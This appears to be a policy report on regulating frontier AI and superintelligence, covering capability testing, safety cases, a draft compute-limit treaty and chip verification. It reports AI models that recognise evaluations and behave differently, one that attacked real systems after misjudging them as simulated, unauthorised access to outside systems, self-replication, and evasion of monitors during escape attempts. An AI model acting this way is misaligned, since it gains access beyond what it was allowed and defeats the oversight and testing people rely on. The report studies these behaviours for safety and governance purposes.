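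Testers need an even earlier warning for open-weight models. Staff of Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI produced a separate framework for these models in November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can respond to a bad test by tightening the safeguards or withdrawing the model. Once the weights are public, AISI notes, people can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and the developer can no longer repair weaknesses in copies it doesn't host. Testers therefore have to find the yellow line before release, with the safeguards off, and try at least as hard to elicit the capability as a determined stranger would afterwards.

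## Showing that a line has not been crossed

Testing can prove that a system has a forbidden capability, but failed attempts never quite prove that it doesn't. If a model breaks into a well-defended network once, that is enough to show it can, provided it didn't cheat and the testers didn't leave a way in by mistake. A model that fails to break in may lack the skill, but it may also have had poor tools or too little time, or it may have held back.

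This is awkward for regulators, because they rely on a negative result every time they approve a model, and honest testers word such results cautiously. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Based on access to the model and some information from Anthropic, its developer, METR thought this was unlikely but was uncertain. A law that bans systems with this capability would have to specify whether "unlikely" is enough for approval.

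### Why a low score can mislead

A test can easily underestimate a model by stopping it too soon. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI let models work for far longer than usual on seven sets of tasks. Published tests on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, typically allow about 16,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), but the researchers allowed 10 million. Larger budgets substantially improved results in hacking, mathematics and several other areas, though some tasks gained much less. The newer models scored higher at large budgets, so a small fixed budget can hide more of a model's ability as models advance.

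A tester can check for this problem by seeing whether the score is still climbing when the budget runs out. If it is, the tester hasn't reached the model's limit. A score that has levelled off is more reassuring, although a cap on the number of steps can also cause this. McFadyen and colleagues also used only simple, general techniques, so a specialist might have got better results from the same models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

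Even a thorough test only covers a model as it was when tested. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. A certificate for the earlier version would have carried the same product name. A model can also improve without any change to its weights, for example if someone builds a better scaffold for it. If the weights are open, anyone can train the model further or build such a scaffold, and they have no reason to tell a regulator.

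### When the model recognises the test

Testers want to learn how a model behaves in ordinary use, but many models can now tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to sort them. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the best about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. Because the models were asked directly whether each record came from a test, these figures are closer to an upper limit on how often models notice tests unprompted.

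Without being prompted, some models raise the possibility that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese outlet Ifeng, which reported the figure, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

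The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they may be being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in a setting that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the setting as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they remark that they are being tested.

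In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, investigators who examined the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or even of whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect. In another case, according to *A Calibrated Instrument*, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

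Recognising a test can make a model behave worse as well as better, because it may decide that nothing in a simulation matters. AISI investigated Claude Mythos 5, which had attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026, and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In replays, it often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. This advice is sound, but good behaviour in a test the model recognises is still weaker evidence than bad behaviour.

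### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers run a model 300 times and it never does the forbidden thing. If the runs are independent and the model has probability *p* of doing it on each one, the chance of a clean record over *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually set the upper bound on *p* at the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

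At a rate of 1%, a million uses would produce 10,000 forbidden acts. Popular AI systems handle a million requests very quickly, so testers need an enormous number of trials before the upper bound on that rate is low enough to be reassuring.

| Clean trials | Highest rate compatible with them | Forbidden acts in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
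| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The same arithmetic applies to capability tests. In the larger Fudan study of self-replication, 21 of the 32 systems failed all ten of their trials. Ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% (3/*n* is slightly too high for so few trials). A system with that rate would have a 95% chance of copying itself at least once in another ten attempts. The study is therefore only weak evidence that these 21 systems cannot copy themselves, although it is good evidence that the other 11 can.

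The bound also covers only situations like those in the trials. If the trials resemble 90% of real use, and the model misbehaves one time in five in the other 10%, its overall rate could be 2.9%, or 29,000 forbidden acts in a million uses, after the same 300 clean trials. Hostile users make this worse because they look for situations that testers didn't think of. A similar gap arises if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, and running more trials that it can recognise doesn't help.

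Repeating the same scenarios can also give false comfort. If a tester runs ten scenarios 30 times each and the model always acts the same way within a scenario, the 300 runs provide only ten independent pieces of evidence, and the bound is again 26%.

Finally, the calculation assumes that testers notice every breach. If they notice only half, the bound doubles. Searches can easily miss incidents. After scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In August 2026 it found a fourth, in a set of relevant transcripts that the search had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no further cases of similar or worse severity. The second search is far better evidence than the first,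 though Claude read only the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial filter had flagged.

### How much notice a warning line gives

If testers can't be sure a model is below a red line, they can at least try to stop some way short of it. The yellow lines of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement serve this purpose. How much time they allow depends on how fast models improve.

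METR tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend held, a government that banned models with a horizon above 80 hours and set its warning line at 40 would have about 3.6 months between the two. A warning line at a quarter of the banned level would give about 7.2 months' notice, and one at about a tenth would give a year.

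Even 3.6 months is less than the six months that may pass between the home secretary's reviews under the British draft bill. A regulator that tests every three months may learn of a crossing three months late, with less than three weeks left to respond. Outsiders also see new models late. METR's observations of Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026 but appeared only on 9 November.

Progress also comes in jumps, because companies release models one at a time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. If a regulator had set a warning line at 5.5 hours and a red line at 11, that single release would have crossed both, leaving the regulator no notice.

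The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the current pace. A warning line at half the forbidden level is pointless if the measurement can be off by that much. METR has since moved to harder tasks, which should help, but the regulator still needs a margin for measurement error on top of the margin for progress.

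The trend may not last, either. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, so an official who relied on that record would have expected a line set at half the forbidden level to give more than six months' notice. The error could also run the other way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks overstate what models can do. It finds that horizons at an 80% success rate, extrapolated from METR's measure, are 33 times those OpenAI reports for real work inside the company, and that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026.

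If Naam is right, a model would cross a warning line based on METR's measure long before it could do comparable work in an office. That is a serious objection to using the measure for forecasts about jobs or research. It matters less for a red line on cyberattacks, where an attacker can discard failed attempts and a model may not need to be reliable. It would be better to base both lines on tests that resemble the forbidden act, and to estimate the pace of progress separately for each.

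### Arguing that a model cannot replicate

A safety case requires the developer to set out all these doubts, which a pass mark reduces to a yes or a no. The signatories in Venice wanted safety cases from developers of the most capable models. A safety case starts with a precise claim about a particular model in a particular use. The developer then divides the claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can examine. The developer also states the assumptions, so that the reviewer knows what would overturn the conclusion.

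To replicate itself, a model must complete every stage from obtaining the weights to keeping a copy running. A developer who wants to show that it can't do this therefore only needs to identify one stage that it can't complete. But the claim has to hold for every route through the stages and remain true over time.

| What the developer must show | Evidence that would support it | Where the argument is weak now |
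|---|---|---|
| The analysis covers every realistic route | Outside experts search for routes the developer missed | Nobody can prove that a list of routes is complete |
| The model fails at some stage on each route | Realistic tests, with refusals removed | The best models already succeed against poorly defended computers |
| The testers drew out its best performance | Scores that level off as budgets grow, and outsiders who can't raise them | Scores on some hard tasks are still rising at the largest budgets tested |
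| The model was not hiding its ability | Checks that reliably catch deliberate underperformance | The checks become less accurate with larger models and harder tasks |
| The conclusion will stay true | A wide margin, an expiry date and a new test for each version | Progress is fast and uneven |

The argument works only if all five claims are true, so it can be weak even when each claim is convincing on its own. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each claim, and the doubts are unrelated, the reviewer should be only about 77% sure of the conclusion. Real doubts are often related, which can raise or lower that figure.

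The problem in the second row already defeats the claim that the strongest models can't replicate. After Palisade's experiment, a developer could hardly assure a regulator of this for a model like Claude Opus 4.6. The developer could honestly make a narrower claim, such as "this model cannot copy itself out of our data centre". The argument would then rest on locked weights, limits on outgoing data, and monitors (usually other AI systems) that watch what the model does.

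Monitoring is now a weaker basis for showing that a line has not been crossed. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had anticipated. According to Ifeng, in the least protected of AISI's simulated environments, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model's safeguards were off, the monitor saw only its actions, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions, so monitoring can still be part of a safety case. But the developer would have to show that it works against this model, since results from the previous one may no longer apply. The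 narrower claim is no use for open-weight models, because their weights leave the data centre on the day of release.

Reviewers also have to see the evidence, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard that is. METR had unusually deep access to the company and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but other scientists then have to trust METR's judgement or do without it.

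A safety case can also mislead regulators more easily than a pass mark can, because the company that wants to sell the model writes it, and a skilful author can make thin evidence look thorough. Regulators could reduce this risk by setting pass marks for individual claims, such as a minimum testing budget, and by paying a separate team to look for flaws in the argument.

### Who pays for the mistakes

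Whatever method regulators use to decide, they will make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm stops a model that doesn't have the forbidden capability, and a miss lets through one that does. With a given test, a stricter pass mark means fewer misses but more false alarms.

In this example, 200 models come up for approval and ten of them are actually dangerous. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

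| Pass mark | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 6 | 4 | 19 |
| Strict | 9 | 1 | 57 |

The strict mark stops three more dangerous models and 38 more harmless ones, or about 13 false alarms for each extra catch. That trade is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. Nearly everyone would say that it does when the model can help with a biological weapon, but it probably doesn't when the model can only help with phishing emails. Even under the strict mark, most of the models that the regulator stops are harmless, and their developers will protest.

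When there is a false alarm, the developer loses sales and its lead over rivals. Its customers suffer too, for instance if a hospital has to wait a year for a better diagnostic tool. The harm from a miss falls largely on people who never bought the product or agreed to the risk, some of them in countries with no say in the approval. A company that sets its own pass mark therefore has a reason to be lenient. Officials may be stricter, because a miss can end a career, while the patients who would have benefited from a delayed model seldom find out.

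Making developers pay for the damage from misses would correct part of this, but no company could pay for a pandemic. Regulators can more easily make false alarms less burdensome. If crossing a warning line leads only to a month of further tests, they can set the line low and accept frequent false alarms. They have less room for leniency where a mistake is permanent. Public weights can't be recalled, so an open-weight model should have to meet a stricter standard than a hosted one with the same scores.

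## Limiting computing power and research instead

A ban on superintelligence has to work before there is a finished model to test, so a government needs a rule it can check before training begins. Officials can count a developer's chips and estimate how much computation the planned training will use. Drafters who want to ban superintelligence therefore end up regulating computing power, as the American bill does with its pause above 10^25 operations and the British draft does with its records of who gets AI chips.

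The most detailed plan of this kind is a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

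### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

The first of the draft's fifteen articles forbids member states from developing superintelligence or letting anyone else develop it on their territory. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is similar to the alternative test in the Sanders–Casar bill. Inspectors would rarely need this definition, because any unauthorised training above the treaty's limits automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. The treaty sets these limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a chip performs.

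| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Anyone may carry it out without telling the authorities |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports it in advance and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may carry it out, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception, for example for medicine or self-driving cars |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Nobody may carry it out |

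The upper limit is deliberately lower than the amount of computation used to train frontier models, because nobody knows how much training a dangerous model needs and the authors expected training methods to improve. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had already passed 10^25 by then. People could keep using existing models, but the separate limit of 10^23 would stop them from training those models much further.

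A developer planning a training run in the middle band would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors from both countries would visit the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

These measures work only if the authorities know where the chips are. The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster with more capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site that inspectors can access. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each state would register its clusters,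 update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

New chips are easier to track than those already sold because few companies control their production. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing chip industry makes this harder, though Scher and colleagues still think it feasible. To find chips already sold, governments would combine compulsory declarations with sales records, satellite images, electricity data, informers and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

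Inspectors would continuously monitor declared sites, using tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. They could also rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether the results matched. Owners could use their chips to run existing models but not to train large new ones.

An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It decides by consensus, which causes two problems. The head of the technical body can lower a FLOP limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. A government that wanted stronger models could therefore refuse to lower the limit and wait for training methods to improve. The council must also approve each short-notice inspection of a suspicious site by consensus. As drafted, this seems to let either country veto inspections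 on its own territory, where the other would most want to send inspectors.

### Sixteen chips, five years

A training run's length is its total FLOP divided by the number of chips and by the useful FLOP each chip performs per second. An H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion FLOP per second at the precision the draft uses as its standard, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) is a reasonable figure. At that rate, a thousand chips would reach the treaty's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in 10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

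| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |
| 1.5 million | 17 seconds | 28 minutes |

The bottom row corresponds to Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known data centre. The research group Epoch AI estimates its capacity in *Trends in AI*. No developer could in practice use that many chips so efficiently for half an hour, but frontier companies are clearly so far above the limit that the treaty would end their current business of training ever larger models.

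The same calculation explains the choice of 16 chips. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the threshold could reach the level that requires approval in under three weeks, but would need years to reach the level that nobody may exceed. The paper's estimates are shorter, at 11.7 days for 1,000 chips and two years for 16, because they are based on faster, less precise arithmetic and better use of the chips. Someone cheating would use the faster method, so inspectors should plan for two years rather than five.

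The paper's timetable for finding chips closely follows these figures. Authorities would locate clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. Under the paper's assumptions, a forbidden run would take 117 days on 100 chips, so officials would find a cluster of that size shortly before it could finish one. But the treaty text gives states only 120 days to locate and move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The two-year timetable is more believable because, by the paper's own account, clusters below about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

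Finding nearly all the chips may not be enough, because the danger depends on the number still hidden, not their share of the total. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If a state gathered 100,000 of them at one hidden site, it could complete a forbidden training run in an afternoon.

Someone might evade the treaty by spreading one training run over many small clusters. To prevent this, the draft treaty counts chips that share a fast connection as a single cluster and limits the memory of unmonitored clusters. But Barnett (2026) reports in *The Closing Window* that companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to train efficiently across distant sites. Barnett, who helped write the treaty, suggests that governments could reduce the permitted cluster size or look for suspicious internet traffic. A smaller limit would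 bring many more laboratories and small companies under inspection.

### How quickly the limit goes stale

A fixed limit allows stronger models each year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues assume that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as strong as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. To keep out the same models, the council would have to lower the limit from 10^24 to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

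The threefold estimate now looks low. It comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study, while *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a later estimate of about six times for modern models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on some of these estimates, gives a best guess of ten times when later stages of training are included. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, and forecasts about 20 times for the year ahead.

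| Yearly fall in the computation needed | What 10^24 FLOP would be worth in two years, in today's FLOP | What today's 10^24 model would then need | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6.6 months |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 50 days |
| 10-fold | 10^26 | 10^22 | 18 days |
| 20-fold | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^21 | 4.5 days |

By Ho's best guess, after two years it would take only 10^22 FLOP to train a model at today's upper limit, and the treaty requires neither approval nor notice for a run of that size. If the compute needed fell threefold a year instead, it would take a little over four years to reach that point.

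These estimates are poor, as Ho admits. His 80% range runs from two to 50, and MIRI's from two to 200. Researchers know the training compute of only a few models, and they measure ability with benchmarks that developers may have trained for. One critic argued that progress could be as much as nine times slower than Ho had estimated in an earlier paper. MIRI, which gives the high figure, wants a ban, but a commenter who disputed that figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* also thought a threefold estimate was too low. A prudent drafter would plan for tenfold progress but expect that figure to be wrong.

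It's also unclear whether progress would continue at the same pace under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the design it replaced. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a breakdown of the 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, with all but a factor of 2.6 depending on scale.

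If new methods help mainly in larger runs, a treaty that stops runs from growing would also slow the rate at which new methods weaken its limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a simple model in which abilities stagnate once computing power stops growing, but it adds that researchers confined to small runs might learn to make better use of them. The historical breakdown also provides only limited reassurance, because it covers runs only up to about 10^23 FLOP. A developer could train at ten times that scale without breaking the treaty, and so get all of those gains.

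### A weaker proxy than it was

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the standard case for compute thresholds in 2024. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, developers can estimate the amount in advance, and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler recommended thresholds as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. European law uses its threshold this way, presuming that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk and giving its developer extra duties. MIRI's draft uses a compute threshold to impose a ban, so setting it at the wrong level would do more harm. A filter set too low makes some companies run unnecessary tests, whereas a ban set too low stops useful models and one set too high may allow a catastrophe.

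Sara Hooker argued the same year that the relationship between computation and risk was uncertain and changing fast. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developments since she wrote that have mostly supported her.

The biggest change is that models now reason at length before they answer. A developer can therefore make a model more capable without further training by letting it reason for longer, as AISI's tests with larger token budgets showed. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold rules imposes any duty based on the computation a model uses when it runs. Barnett notes that very long reasoning may need a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching. But they would also have to find out what the model was working on, which is harder than telling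 whether someone is training a new one.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, has weakened the link between computation and ability in another way. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI used a smaller model and concentrated on this later stage of training. The draft treaty counts reinforcement learning towards its limits, so a developer couldn't use it to escape them. But ranking the two models by training compute would place GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, the more capable model.

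Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is a more direct threat. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computation. Even if governments banned the training of new large models, developers could still transfer the abilities of existing ones to small models. The treaty's approved list of methods could exclude distillation in the middle band, but nobody would check runs below 10^22 FLOP.

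Limiting compute is still useful. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and companies would hardly pay for that if clever methods alone were enough. But a compute limit can't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. For instance, the small Qwen model that copied itself across four machines in Palisade's demonstration would stay in circulation, because anyone can already download it.

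### Forbidding research

Scher and colleagues also want to stop research into methods that reduce the computation needed, because such methods weaken the limit. Otherwise, dangerous models would eventually need no more than a home computer. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they think nobody should. They also worry that the computation needed could drop suddenly, with little warning. By one estimate, the Transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the threefold rate. An approach unlike today's neural networks might need very few chips.

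The treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train
- ways to spread training over many sites, or otherwise escape the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips and their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" work, which nobody may do. States would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

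That condition will be difficult to apply. A chemist who finds a cheaper way to train a model of molecules may also have found a cheaper way to train a chatbot. The draft is also unclear about whether the research ban covers techniques that improve a finished model without changing its weights, such as a better scaffold. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting, but the authors' commentary says the ban should cover better algorithms for running models.

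To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in organisations whose work is close to forbidden research. Inspectors of permitted training runs would look for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum.

Scher and colleagues argue that the number of people to watch is manageable. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. If a government tried to assemble a secret team from this group, others would probably notice the absences. But far more people would need watching if less prominent people can make the discoveries. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge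 of the field. Scher and colleagues concede that a project on an alternative kind of AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers. Satellites would not detect such a project, and its result could be stored on a memory stick.

These limits would burden many people outside the companies trying to build superintelligence. Scientists use fast, efficient chips to forecast the weather and simulate new materials, so a ban on improving AI chips would slow their work. Universities would have to drop parts of their courses. Thousands of people who had broken no law would have to explain their work to officials, some of them from a rival power. American courts might also find that a ban on publishing mathematics violates freedom of speech. Since 1946, the United States has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created, but the Supreme Court has never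 ruled on whether that is constitutional.

Scher and colleagues concede much of this. They call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defend them as necessary because models improve through both computing power and algorithms, so progress could continue through one if only the other were limited. Their argument is hard to dispute for a halt of several decades, which they want governments to prepare for. For a pause of a year or two, governments could instead keep lowering the FLOP limit as methods improved, with much less intrusion into laboratories. Barnett, however, thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research.

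The authors admit that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise chips. They answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a successful superintelligence project might give unrivalled power to between one and ten people. They suggest shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison persuades only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. For those who think it is a century away, or impossible, surveillance of scientists would bring very little benefit. Shared control by Washington and Beijing would also do little to protect a researcher whom both governments wanted to silence.

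A newer problem for the ban is that AI systems increasingly do research themselves. The treaty allowed people to keep running the models that existed when it was written, because its drafters judged that those models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. METR's uncertain verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2 makes that judgement less safe. Interviews with human researchers would reveal little about experiments that a model designs and runs on its own.

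Inspectors would then have to monitor how people use existing models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that checks on chips could give high confidence only if they covered virtually all the relevant clusters, because running a model takes so few chips. The treaty's threshold is too high for this. It lets clusters with up to 1,280 gigabytes of memory go unmonitored, and Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1,000 gigabytes, so an unmonitored cluster could probably run one of the strongest downloadable models.

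### What a chip can reveal in 2026

Governments could avoid some of these inspections if chips reported where they were and what they were doing. Reporting location is much closer to being practical. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key built into it. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area further. The method can show that a chip is still in the right region, but not which building it is in.

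Engineers have demonstrated this on H100s, according to Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains that manufacturers could add it to existing advanced chips by updating the firmware, the software built into the hardware. But a smuggler can decline the update. A missing reply is suspicious if officials know who bought the chip, but they still won't know where the chip has gone.

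The US Congress has been considering such a requirement in the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that would make exporters of advanced AI chips include location checks. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* opposes the bill, arguing that the added function would give hackers a new way in. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports it and replies that the bill forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring one. Either way, the bill falls short of what Barnett wants for a halt, which is a chip that stops working unless it can prove where it is.

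Products already on sale do less. *5G CATS* (2026) describes an optional Nvidia service that reports whether chips are inside a permitted region but leaves any response to the exporter or the authorities. Nvidia's newer chips can also prove that they are running approved firmware, but that proof doesn't include their location. *5G CATS* proposes a separate security chip that would use 5G signals to determine location and could act against a device in the wrong place.

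Even if a chip's location is verified, it may be doing forbidden work. The ideal device for enforcing a FLOP limit would count the operations in each training run and report the total, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such counters as far from ready and finds no working prototype. Inspectors have cruder methods, such as checking that the cables between chips are slow. Training currently requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables can answer users' questions but can't easily train a large model. This method works only while training needs fast connections, which is one reason the treaty would restrict research into training without them.

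Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that monitoring devices secure enough for rival states would take another two to five years to develop, and longer to install. They doubt that current chips could resist tampering by a government that owns the data centre. Until better devices exist, the treaty would depend on inspectors inside the data centres. If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and the inspectors would stay to make sure they weren't switched back on.

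## What weapons treaties show about verification

Arms control inspectors have long visited the factories and military sites of rival states, and some arms control treaties ban things that are hard to define. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both define a weapon largely by its owner's purpose. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans a result, the nuclear explosion, without defining the term. Inspectors have overseen the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that states declared under the chemical convention. The Soviet Union secretly violated the biological convention for as long as it was bound by it. The nuclear test ban has worked well for large explosions, but governments are now accusing each other of setting off tiny ones.

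### Any poison, if someone means it as a weapon

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and in 1915 the German army used it to kill soldiers at Ypres. A treaty that banned chlorine outright would stop waterworks from using it, but exempting every poison with a civilian use would let armies keep it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW has enforced since it took effect in 1997, avoids this problem by defining chemical weapons according to their purpose. It counts all toxic chemicals and their ingredients as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

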